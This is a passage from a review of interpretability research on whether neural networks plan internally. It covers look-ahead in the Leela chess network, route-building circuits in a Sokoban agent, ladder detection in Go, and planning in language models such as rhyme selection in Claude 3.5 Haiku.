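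Cruz writes that damaging one line "often leads the model to pick the alternative move sequence", but doesn't say how often. The reported results are average shifts in log odds, which were smaller than in puzzles with one line. When two moves start with nearly equal odds, even a small shift can change which one ranks first. The four groups shown are also small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

Does this amount to internal search? A rise in one move's probability after damage to the other doesn't require the network to have compared them, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose two moves have 45% each and all the others share 10%. If patching lowers only the second move's score, by 0.5 before the conversion to probabilities, the new probability of the first is

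$$\frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.45\,e^{-0.5} + 0.10} \approx 0.55$$

The first move gains ten points although its own evaluation has not changed. Cruz's result could come from a network that scores each move separately, using one later move, and picks the highest score. Such a network would compare lines in a weak sense, because the later moves affect its choice. The result doesn't show that the network compares the positions at the ends of the lines.

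L12H12 mostly keeps the two lines separate. It links each line's third-move square to the same line's first-move square, with no significant links between the lines. It can also favour the squares of the correct line when the network plays a different move, so the network can represent a later move from a line it rejects. Sandmann and colleagues also report look-ahead in puzzles where the network discards the winning move in its final layers.

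The head L12H12 didn't keep lines separate in a few positions that Cruz composed by hand, each with two different first moves leading to mate in two. It also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Cruz suggests that the network is evaluating several winning lines in a sophisticated way. But the head may just link mating squares to promising first moves, whether or not they belong to the same line. The network didn't always choose a mate in these positions, even in simple ones.

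### Breaking BT4 into readable parts

Patching a square can't show which information there mattered. Single numbers inside the network are also hard to interpret, because each tends to contribute to many unrelated concepts. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for each of BT4's attention modules and for each of the small networks that process squares separately. Each substitute rebuilds the original's output from a dictionary of 16,384 features, with only 30 active at any square. Because so few are active at once, many features correspond to something a chess player can name, such as an enemy knight or a square where the queen could give mate.

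Three chess players scored the features from 1 to 5 for how consistently each responded to one kind of thing. Features from the small networks averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the original network's neurons. However, the substitutes copy the original network imperfectly, accounting for more than 60% of the variation in its outputs. The attention copies are least accurate in the middle layers, where information about future moves should be travelling.

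To trace how the network arrives at a move, Lin and colleagues returned to the original network and changed one feature at a time. If a feature has activation $a$ and adds the direction $\mathbf{w}$ to the network's internal state $\mathbf{h}$, the changed state is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,a\,\mathbf{w}$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature's contribution. For their main example, they kept the 200 features whose removal most changed the move's probability. They then removed each one in turn and connected it to every later feature whose activation changed by more than 10%. They call the resulting diagram a reasoning pathway.

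One of their examples is a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4, the same combination that Jenner and colleagues used as an illustration. The pathway for the knight move contains a group of rook-attack features on h4, and a feature in the last layer carries their information back to g6. The pathway also represents the black pawn's control of g6, which is some evidence about the opponent's side of the line, where patching had little effect. But it doesn't show that the network represents how the pawn's capture of the knight would clear the h-file for the rook.

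### A mate in one that comes second

The main example is a position in which White can mate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, and gives an exchange of queens on d7 26.1%. Its top choice, at 35.8%, is a pawn capture on g7 that also gives check, so it would miss the mate in single-pass play.

The pathway shows that BT4 has much of the information it needs. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen when she lands on h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting their links between the two squares lowered the mate's probability only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Reversing the features instead of removing them, with $\alpha = -2$, lowered it to 0.7%. The reversal shows the network is sensitive to this information, but a reversed feature is an unnatural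 input, so cutting the links is a better guide to how much they contribute.

The mate also depends on Black's own knight on g7, which blocks a black rook on f7 from defending h7. A feature that marks squares the rook protects is active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook did defend the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. Several later features that represent a queen attack on h7 also weakened or switched off. This is a good causal test because the network responded to the false information that h7 was defended much as a chess player would.

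Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 prefers the pawn capture because it gives too much weight to defence. With White's pawn on g2, the network treats the white queen on h3 as protected and the king as safe, and it underestimates the urgency of the attack. Removing the pawn raised the probability BT4 gives the mate to 91.7%, and leaving the pawn in place but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%.

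The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the two large numbers make it seem. The g2 pawn protects the queen and shields the king, so without it White has good reasons to avoid the other moves. The mate's probability may have risen mostly because those moves became worse. Lin and colleagues also tested individual steps in their explanation, and the effects were small. Reversing a feature that responds to queen exchanges raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, and copying a threat feature from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Most of the rise of more than 60 points remains unexplained.

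Even the shallowest tree search, which tries each legal move and checks whether the game is over, would find this mate. BT4 represents the attackers and defenders, but it evidently doesn't run a reliable check of that kind.

### Separate computations for separate moves

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of BT4's two highest-rated moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. The overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features.

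| Positions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Top move ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% |
| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% |
| Top two moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

Lin and colleagues then measured how strongly the features affect one another. In positions with a clear favourite, removing one feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, compared with 1.8% for features in the other move's pathway. They describe this as parallel reasoning about different candidate moves.

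The numbers are better evidence for "parallel" than for "reasoning". A network that scored moves by simple heuristics would also score them in parallel, and it could easily use different features for a knight move and a queen move. The policy head makes this separation more likely because it scores each move from the move's own source and target squares. By the last layer, nearly all of the measured influence on a move comes from features on those two squares.

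The weak influence between pathways also counts against the idea that the network compares candidates closely. If BT4 used the result of one line to decide how carefully to examine another, removing features from the first should disturb the second. However, the clearest figures come from positions with an obvious favourite, where there is little to compare. Positions where the choice is close would be a better test, and the overlap is somewhat higher in those.

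### How the ability to find mates fades with distance

Forced mates can also be used to estimate how far ahead the network looks, because the length of the shortest win is known. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 in single-pass play on 20,000 Lichess puzzles for each length up to mate in four, and on 5,000 for mate in five. The table shows their results alongside the solving rates from Miłosz and colleagues, who also calculated the probability that sampling each attacking move from the policy would produce the whole solution.

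| | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 | Mate in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, Lin and colleagues | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |
| Solved, Miłosz and colleagues | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Probability of the whole solution | 91.5% | 81.9% | 61.5% | 34.4% | 16.1% |

The two studies' results differ most on mate in five. Miłosz and colleagues used only puzzles in which mate takes exactly five moves, since the Lichess category includes longer ones, and they required every attacking move to preserve the mate. Lin and colleagues don't state their scoring rule, so different scoring may explain part of the gap.

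Dividing each probability in the last row by the one before it, as with the solving rates earlier, gives a rough estimate for the first move alone. The results are 90% for mate in two, 75% for three, 56% for four and 47% for five. BT4's probability falls gradually as the mates get longer, whereas a search with a fixed depth would find almost every mate within its limit and do much worse beyond it.

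In a mate in five, the mating move is the ninth move of the line. Cruz found only a weak signal of the seventh move, in a smaller network. BT4 may look further ahead, but nobody has measured how far in the same way. A simpler explanation is that the network often finds the start of a long combination without representing its end, because the first few moves already lead to a position with a dangerous attack.

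The value head's mistakes fit this explanation. In positions where BT4 chose the wrong move and fine-tuning corrected it, the original value head's median estimate of the chance of winning minus the chance of losing was just 0.02, which is close to even, although these positions contained a winning move. If the network had followed the winning line to its end and then rejected it for some other reason, the estimate would probably have been higher.

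### The distance from a tree search

A tree search holds future moves in memory, evaluates the positions that each line leads to, and compares them. Studies of Leela have found parts of this process. The evidence that the network stores a later move and uses it to choose the present one is strong for the third move, fair for the fifth in some types of puzzle, and marginal for the seventh. The evidence that it evaluates different first moves through mostly separate features comes from a broad set of BT4 positions, but doesn't show how far ahead the network looks. Cruz's evidence from examining two lines together extends only to the third move of each and comes from a few hundred selected puzzles. It supports internal search in the weak sense that two short lines compete through their scores.

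No experiment has found the remaining parts of a tree search. The probes and features reveal moves, attacks and threats, but not a complete future board or a separate evaluation of one. The opponent's replies have no significant direct effect when they land on squares that the solver's moves don't, although a tree search depends equally on both players' moves. Information can pass directly from the fifth move to the first, and the two strongest candidates barely affect each other's computation. The network could still run a tree search that these methods miss, especially if it spreads the search over many heads.

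Nearly all of these experiments use lines in which the opponent has a single obvious reply, and Cruz's two-line puzzles require one in both lines. The experiments therefore leave out the branching that makes calculation hard for human players. A sacrifice that Black can accept or decline in several ways would test whether the network computes a different answer to each reply, but nobody has yet examined Leela's internals for this.

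## Planning in networks trained on other tasks or trained to predict the future

Researchers have found representations of future moves in Leela and some of the links between them, but not the procedure that produces them. They understand more about a network that solves Sokoban, a single-player puzzle. They can read out its whole plan, replace it with another, and trace in the weights how the network builds plans.

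### A puzzle network that improves with waiting

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small walled grid onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push against a wall can make a level unsolvable. For *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on 900,000 generated four-box levels. The networks learned only from rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, and a small penalty per step. They had no built-in simulator for trying out steps, and unlike Leela, they weren't trained on the output of a search.

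The best design was recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory has a set of numbers for every square of the grid. DRC(D,N), short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, is a stack of D layers that runs N times before each step. If $f$ is one run of the stack, $i_t$ the encoded board and $s$ the memory, then DRC(3,3) computes

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

That makes nine sequential layers of computation, fewer than the 15 in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. But the next step continues from $s_t$, whereas Leela starts each evaluation from scratch.

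After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. A deep convolutional network without memory solved 96%. A network designed to simulate future steps with a learned model solved 84%, and one whose structure copies a classical planning algorithm solved 56%. The two networks with general-purpose layers therefore did better than the two built for planning.

The 96% also shows that most of these levels don't require a memory. Guez and colleagues made a harder set from levels that a small DRC failed ten times in a row when its memory was wiped at every step. Jenner and colleagues similarly used a weak network to select chess puzzles. On the harder levels, forcing the trained agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start raised the share it solved by about 5%. A recurrent network whose memory wasn't arranged as a grid gained nothing from waiting.

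A network that only matched the board against stored patterns would gain little from seeing the same board again, so the improvement suggests a computation that continues over several steps. But Guez and colleagues define planning only by behaviour, and their tests can't show what the network computes during those steps.

They also compared repeating layers with stacking them. A network of nine different layers, each run once, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but eventually solved more of the harder levels, 94% against 91.5%. A single layer run nine times did worse than both on ordinary levels. On the hardest set, an external tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of levels in 10 hours, while the nine-layer network solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

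### Reading the plan and replacing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and used probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe uses only the 32 numbers that one layer holds at the square and has just 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. These probes did far better than probes that received the raw board. Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

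They then edited the network's activations to change its plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route and made 200 of each type by rotating and reflecting the designs. At the squares on the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the move that leads along it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

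With changes to the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. In the first layer, the success rate for boxes was lower, at 56.2%. Jenner's team had no comparable result for Leela's third move. The Sokoban test is somewhat easier than the chess equivalent would be, because the change at the start of the long route nearly determines the next step. But the agent still had to complete the route, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the plan changed too.

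Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the network during the first 50 million steps of training. Probes could read the plan well from the same copies that gained from extra waiting time. This is weak evidence that the network uses its plans, since many abilities improve together during training.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter version of the intervention on difficult standard levels. They tried to change the direction of a single box push and succeeded 49.3% of the time on average. In 82.5% of cases, they could make the box move in at least one alternative direction that didn't immediately ruin the level. After they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan again. Changing the agent's own planned steps worked in only 7.1% of cases on average, so the plan seems to consist mainly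 of routes for boxes.

The Sokoban probe identified at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened, while in Leela the signal for the seventh move is barely measurable. However, the two results measure different things. For each square, the Sokoban probe predicts which way the next box to leave it will go, but not when, and the walls often leave few possible routes. A chess line also depends on the opponent's choice at every second move.

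Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent often walks in a loop near the start of a level, returning to the same place without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. They recorded 13,702 such loops. The plan was usually worse than average when a loop began, and it improved about 60% faster per step during loops than at comparable times. Making the agent stand still for six steps first removed about 75% of the early loops. They also trained versions that received a smaller penalty for waiting than for walking, and these replaced many of their loop steps with waiting. Training on reward had evidently favoured delay while the plan was unfinished. Leela cannot delay in this way in single-pass play, because every position gets the same number of layers.

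### How the weights extend a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler form of the plan, which they could read without probes. The network keeps 96 numbers at each square, 32 in each of its three layers. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board. In 59 channels, which they call path channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction.

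To test their classification, they erased what channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To check whether the difference was due only to the number of channels, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

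The weights between path channels extend a route from both ends. Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 1 to 6, with a box on 1 and a target on 6. The network first activates "push right" at square 1. That push would put the box on 2, and the weights activate "push right" there, then at 3. The last push has to start from square 5, so activation also spreads backward from the target, to 5 and then 4. The two segments meet and form a route. Other weights let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue straight.

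If a wall blocks square 4, the network puts a negative value there. The weights that extend routes backward then carry the negative value to squares 3, 2 and 1, which removes the segment and leaves room for another route. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

When two routes lead a box to the same target, the channels for their first pushes suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for the suppression, both routes stayed active. This intervention shows that two complete lines compete inside the network, which nobody has shown for Leela. In 2024, the team had found no sign that the network generates several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value, though they had low confidence in that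 result.

The selection is much cruder than in a tree search, because the network doesn't need to evaluate the positions at the ends of both routes. It generally takes the shorter route because that one connects the box and target first, and the researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer one. They had trained the network only on 10 × 10 grids, but got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by strengthening the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, which is good evidence that they understood what those weights do.

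Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They interpret the path activations as a learned estimate of value. The activations carry information about whether a route works but contain no direct measure of its length, although the reward penalizes every step. Whether this amounts to pursuing a goal depends on how strictly one defines it. The evidence for the route-building procedure doesn't depend on that definition, and the team found the procedure's main components in four separately trained networks.

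This procedure works partly because pushing a box right has the same effect almost anywhere on the grid, so the network can reuse a few weights at every square. A network can't use this shortcut for most chess combinations. In the knight sacrifice on g6, for example, the next step depends on how Black's capture changes which lines are open.

### Ladders in Go

Ladders, the long forced chases in Go that AlphaGo Zero learned only late in training, are closer to a chess combination because two players alternate moves. The attacker captures the group if the chase reaches the edge of the board, but a defending stone far along the diagonal can let the group escape. The decision to start the chase may therefore depend on a stone many moves away.

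Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, examined how Leela Zero detects these ladder breakers. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, and its largest network has 40 blocks of convolutional layers and 47 million weights. Du used activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues later did in chess, and found that a small part of the network accounts for its judgement of ladders, with one channel by far the most important. Each convolutional layer passes information only to neighbouring points, and this channel registered the breaker nearly as early as that limit allows.

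That speed suggests that the network does little more than carry information across the board. It might just check whether a stone lies on the diagonal. Or it might extend the ladder square by square, much as the Sokoban network extends a route, since that computation could cross the board just as fast. Finding the important channel doesn't show which of these the network does, and Du calls the work a first step toward explaining the mechanism.

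An expert Go player who commented on the post doubted that such networks learn exact procedures for related tasks. Leela Zero sometimes fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture, which means it miscounts the empty points next to the group. The commenter concluded that the network has learned layers of heuristics that make errors in rare cases, and that training seldom corrects these errors.

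Other researchers have beaten KataGo, a stronger Go program, by building a large circular group that it misjudges. The commenter suspected that the network adds up information as it passes from stone to stone, and that in a ring it counts some of it more than once. If so, the network does use a step-by-step computation, but one that works only on groups without loops. "Heuristic" and "algorithm" would then both be partly correct.

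### Finding paths in trees and graphs

Researchers can explain a network more fully when it is trained on a small artificial task, because they know which algorithm would solve the task. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million weights to find paths in trees. Given a list of connections and a goal, the network has to write out the path from the root to the goal.

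The trained network works backward from the goal. This direction involves no choice, because every point in a tree has only one parent, whereas working forward from the root would require choosing among several branches. The network first gathers information about each connection at the position of the lower point, then starts at the goal and climbs one level of the tree per network layer.

This method reaches goals up to five connections away. For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other points at the same time and uses the resulting fragments to find the next step. If that isn't enough, it makes an informed guess. So one network can use an exact procedure on short problems and something more like a heuristic on long ones.

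Jenner had suggested that Leela might likewise start from an attractive later move and look for a way to prepare it. The attention head that moves information from the target square of the third move to that of the first is consistent with this idea. But a chess network isn't given a goal, as the network in the tree task is. It has to find a mate or a winning capture itself, and a chess position, unlike a node in a tree, can be reached from many others.

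Writing out intermediate steps can reduce the number of layers a transformer needs. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same tree task in a one-layer transformer, which writes the backward path and then reverses it.

Graphs are harder than trees because they can contain several routes between the same points. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to decide whether points in a graph are connected, using practically unlimited generated examples. With a suitable mix of examples, the networks learned to search. They built up a set of reachable points for every point in parallel, and each layer merged and expanded these sets. The number of points in a set can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

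But larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither adding weights nor writing out steps solved the problem. The type of graph also matters. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers did well on low-dimensional grids but poorly on high-dimensional ones and on graphs made of many separate chains. A Sokoban level is a two-dimensional grid, so box routes are among the easier cases. The tree of possible chess positions branches at every move and has no such simple layout.

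### Chess networks that write out the future

Researchers can also train a chess network to produce future moves, instead of hoping that it learns to represent them. DiffuSearch, the network in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, learned from lines in which Stockfish chose the moves for both sides. In its standard form, it predicts four moves and the three positions between them:

$$p(a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, s_3, a_3 \mid s_0)$$

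Here $s_0$ is the current position, $a_0$ the move to play and $s_1$ the position it leads to. An ordinary transformer generates such a sequence from left to right, so it fixes $a_0$ before it generates any later positions or moves. DiffuSearch starts with everything after $s_0$ blank. It fills in all the blanks at once, keeps its highest-confidence predictions, clears the rest and repeats this for 20 rounds. Predicted later positions can therefore affect the choice of $a_0$.

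The comparison networks have the same basic design, with about 7 million weights in the standard setting. The two Elo columns show ratings from the paper's own tournament.

| Player | Elo, 10,000 training games | Elo, 100,000 training games | Puzzles solved, 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-move network, single-pass play | 1075 | 1467 | 20.8% |
| The same network with tree search | 1186 | 1469 | 20.7% |
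| Move-value network, one-step lookup | 1294 | 1521 | 24.3% |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 | 58.5% |

Training the network to predict the future as well as the move gained 653 Elo over predicting the move alone with the smaller dataset, and 528 with the larger one. A player with either advantage would be expected to score at least 95 points in 100 games. However, DiffuSearch uses far more computation per move than the best-move network, since it processes a longer sequence 20 times. The advantage also shrank with more data, so it may be much smaller at full scale. Even 100,000 games is only a hundredth of what Ruoss and colleagues used for their strongest network.

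The paper also reports that DiffuSearch beats explicit search by 542 Elo. That search was very weak because it relied on a value network trained on only 10,000 games. With the larger dataset, tree search added only 2 points to the best-move network, while AlphaZero gained almost 700 from 400 simulations. The result is therefore little evidence of how DiffuSearch would compare with a competent search.

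To find out what the network gains from predicting the future, the paper varies the training data and measures how often the network chooses the same move as Stockfish.

| What the network learns to predict | Agreement with Stockfish |
|---|---|
| The next move only | 22.1% |
| Four moves, without the positions between them | 15.1% |
| The next move, then random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
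| The next move, then random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

Future moves alone made the network worse, but the correct positions made it much better. In the fourth row, all moves after the first are random, so the data contains no information about good replies or follow-ups, yet it produces about 90% of the improvement. Most of the gain must therefore come from learning how moves change the board, and perhaps from representing the position just after the chosen move, which one-step lookup also provides. Looking along the best line adds less than two percentage points.

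The later moves in the written lines are also unreliable. With 10,000 training games, the first move was nearly always legal, but only about half of the fourth moves were. With 100,000 games, over 90% of the predicted positions were valid and matched the preceding move.

Ordinary left-to-right training on the same lines reached only 27.4% agreement, so the order in which a network can use the information matters too. Adding layers helped DiffuSearch more than adding rounds of filling in blanks. It did worse than the best-move network with one layer of attention but better with two.

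Hamara and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, also try to replace tree search in chess. Miłosz and colleagues group this network with DiffuSearch as networks that instead use a fixed, shallow procedure, such as a beam search, which extends several lines and keeps only the most promising few. A beam search is still a narrow external search, so the strength of a player that uses one is not evidence that its network looks ahead internally.

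### When training produces heuristics instead

Networks can also combine many narrow rules to solve problems that seem to need a procedure. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics". They classify individual neurons by the rules the neurons appear to follow. One neuron promotes answers such as 5, 05 and 005, and they classify it under two rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results that match a pattern of digits. Neither rule can add two numbers, but many such rules together can favour the correct answer.

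Which solution a network learns may depend on how hard its training examples are relative to its depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for a simplified transformer. With $L$ layers, the transformer can decide whether two points are connected in any graph whose diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between connected points, is at most $3^L$. Two layers are enough for a diameter of 9, and three for 27. The maximum diameter grows this quickly with depth because the network can join stretches of route that it worked out in parallel.

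Training on graphs within that limit pushes the network toward the exact algorithm. Larger graphs push it toward a heuristic based on how many connections each point has, because the algorithm can't solve them and the heuristic still helps somewhat. When Ye and colleagues removed the oversized graphs from the training data, both the simplified transformer and a standard one learned the exact algorithm. Some of the failures on large graphs may come from the choice of training examples, though that doesn't explain why larger networks didn't help in Saparov and colleagues' experiments.

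In chess, separate stretches of a line are harder to work out in parallel, because an earlier move can change which later moves are possible. Each layer may therefore add only a little to the length of line a network can follow. Recurrence gets around this limit by spreading the work over several steps, as in Sokoban, but short lines don't require it. Brinkmann's transformer works back through several levels in one pass, and Leela links the solver's first two moves without recurrence.

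The training signal seems to matter less than one might expect. The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone, Leela learned from the results of searches, and DiffuSearch gained most of its advantage from futures that contained no good moves. In both the Sokoban levels and the selected chess puzzles, a plausible-looking move often fails for a reason that only appears later. In ordinary chess positions, several moves may be good enough, and choosing one of them by a heuristic loses little. This fits Jenner's impression that the look-ahead mechanisms are much less common in random positions.

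If Ye and colleagues' result carries over to chess, training on short combinations would make a network more likely to learn look-ahead, while training on combinations too long for its layers would make it more likely to learn heuristics. A network trained on both, as Leela was, would learn some of each. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same chess network, one only on short forced wins and the other only on long ones, and comparing how well each handles short combinations with unfamiliar themes.

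## Planning and unwritten reasoning in language models

A language model writes text one token at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. A model that has to answer a question immediately is therefore much like a chess network in single-pass play. It has to do any reasoning within one pass, or within a few if the answer is several tokens long.

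The similarity between Leela and language models is limited. Leela evaluates each position from scratch, whereas a language model makes a new pass for every token and can use the activations from its earlier passes. The tokens it writes also become part of its input, so it can work through a problem in writing. Looking ahead is also less useful for the task a language model is trained on. Leela was trained to imitate searches, in which the best move often depends on what the players can do later. A language model is first trained to predict the next token of text that people wrote, and it can often do this well without predicting how the sentence will end.

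### Why written steps help

As in a chess network, the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a language model can take when it answers immediately, however long the question is. Writing tokens before the answer raises this limit, because each token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. If a model with $L$ layers writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the calculation can run through as many as $L(T+1)$ layers in sequence.

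Suppose a model has to apply a rule eight times, starting from 7. The rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. The sequence is 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, so the answer is 40. If the model has 12 layers and needs two of them for each step, it can get only as far as 26, the sixth number, when it answers immediately, and has to guess the rest. If it writes the numbers down, each pass has to do just one step. It reads 7 and writes 22, then reads 22 and writes 11, and so on until it reaches 40. The same 12 layers could continue like this for a hundred steps.

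The limit applies only to steps that must happen in order, and a model can sometimes reduce how many it needs. This rule is famous in mathematics, so the model may have memorised the sequence. It could also learn to take two steps at once, because a number's remainder after division by 4 determines which operations the next two steps use.

Some critics argue that a system that spends the same time on every token can't do principled reasoning on its own. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reply in *What's the plan?* that language models might still plan in simpler, heuristic ways, as people do when they speak.

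### Traces of later words

Researchers first looked for planning by trying to read later tokens from a model's current activations. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. In one example, the prompt is "Madison Square Garden is located in" and the model would continue with "New York City". Pal and colleagues copied one layer's activations at the token "in" into an unrelated prompt, then checked whether the model would still produce "New York City".

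With an optimised prompt, this method identified later tokens with more than 48% accuracy at some layers. Guessing the next token from only the token before it gave about 20%. The test used only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the later tokens easier to predict too. Accuracy on the token after next was 95% where the model gave its next-token prediction a very high probability, and 26% where that probability was low.

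A model that has selected "New York" has in a sense predicted "York" in advance, but it may only have stored the name as a unit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the simpler example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe can predict this model's output far in advance, even though the task requires no planning.

In ordinary text, the traces of later words also fade quickly. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of open models and found that probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each token is. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise found that the signal dropped sharply with distance in a task that asked models for random samples. The signal grew much stronger as context built up, but by then the text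 itself may have made the rest easier to predict, so this isn't clear evidence of a plan that existed from the start.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why a model's activations contain anything useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the model learns to compute something at one token because it will help later, even if it doesn't help with the current prediction. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever helps most with the current prediction also happens to help with later ones.

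Training can produce pre-caching because later tokens read the activations of earlier ones. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for its error at position $j$, the training signal is

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the model's prediction at position $i$, while those with $j > i$ change what it computes there to reduce later errors. Wu and colleagues removed the terms with $j > i$, a method they call myopic training. If a model trained this way does as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching was not necessary for that performance.

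The first experiment used a made-up task that rewards pre-caching. A two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and usually only has to repeat the current one. With probability $p$, it instead has to output $\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$, which depends on the previous ten numbers. The easiest way to do this is to compute $\sin(10x)$ for each number as it arrives, in case a later output depends on it. The table shows the errors, adjusted for $p$. A network that always outputs zero has an adjusted error of 1.26.

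| Probability $p$ | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

Even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of the sines are never needed, the network learned to compute them through ordinary training. So transformers can learn to prepare for the future when doing so helps. On real text, though, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, but a noticeable amount in Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion weights. Current models are far larger, so pre-caching may matter more in them.

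Leela uses information about a later move to choose the present one, which isn't quite the same as pre-caching. A language model would be doing the equivalent if information about a later word helped determine the words before it.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is a good place to look for planning, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and also make sense after the words before it. A model could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write toward it.

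*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers built a partial substitute for the model out of 30 million features and traced which features activated which others, much as Rui Lin's team later did with BT4. They asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

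Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", through features that respond to comparisons.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words before it to fit. When they activated a "green" feature from another poem at the line break, Claude wrote a line that ended in "green", although that didn't rhyme. Making the same change at other tokens had no effect.

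When researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one published sample, the "rabbit" injection produced a line ending in "timid hare", so the injected feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

Inserting a different ending changed the words the model wrote before it. Jenner's team did not have this kind of result for Leela. Writing toward a given ending is easier than finding a chess combination in one respect, because many sentences can end in "green", while a combination usually works with only one sequence of moves.

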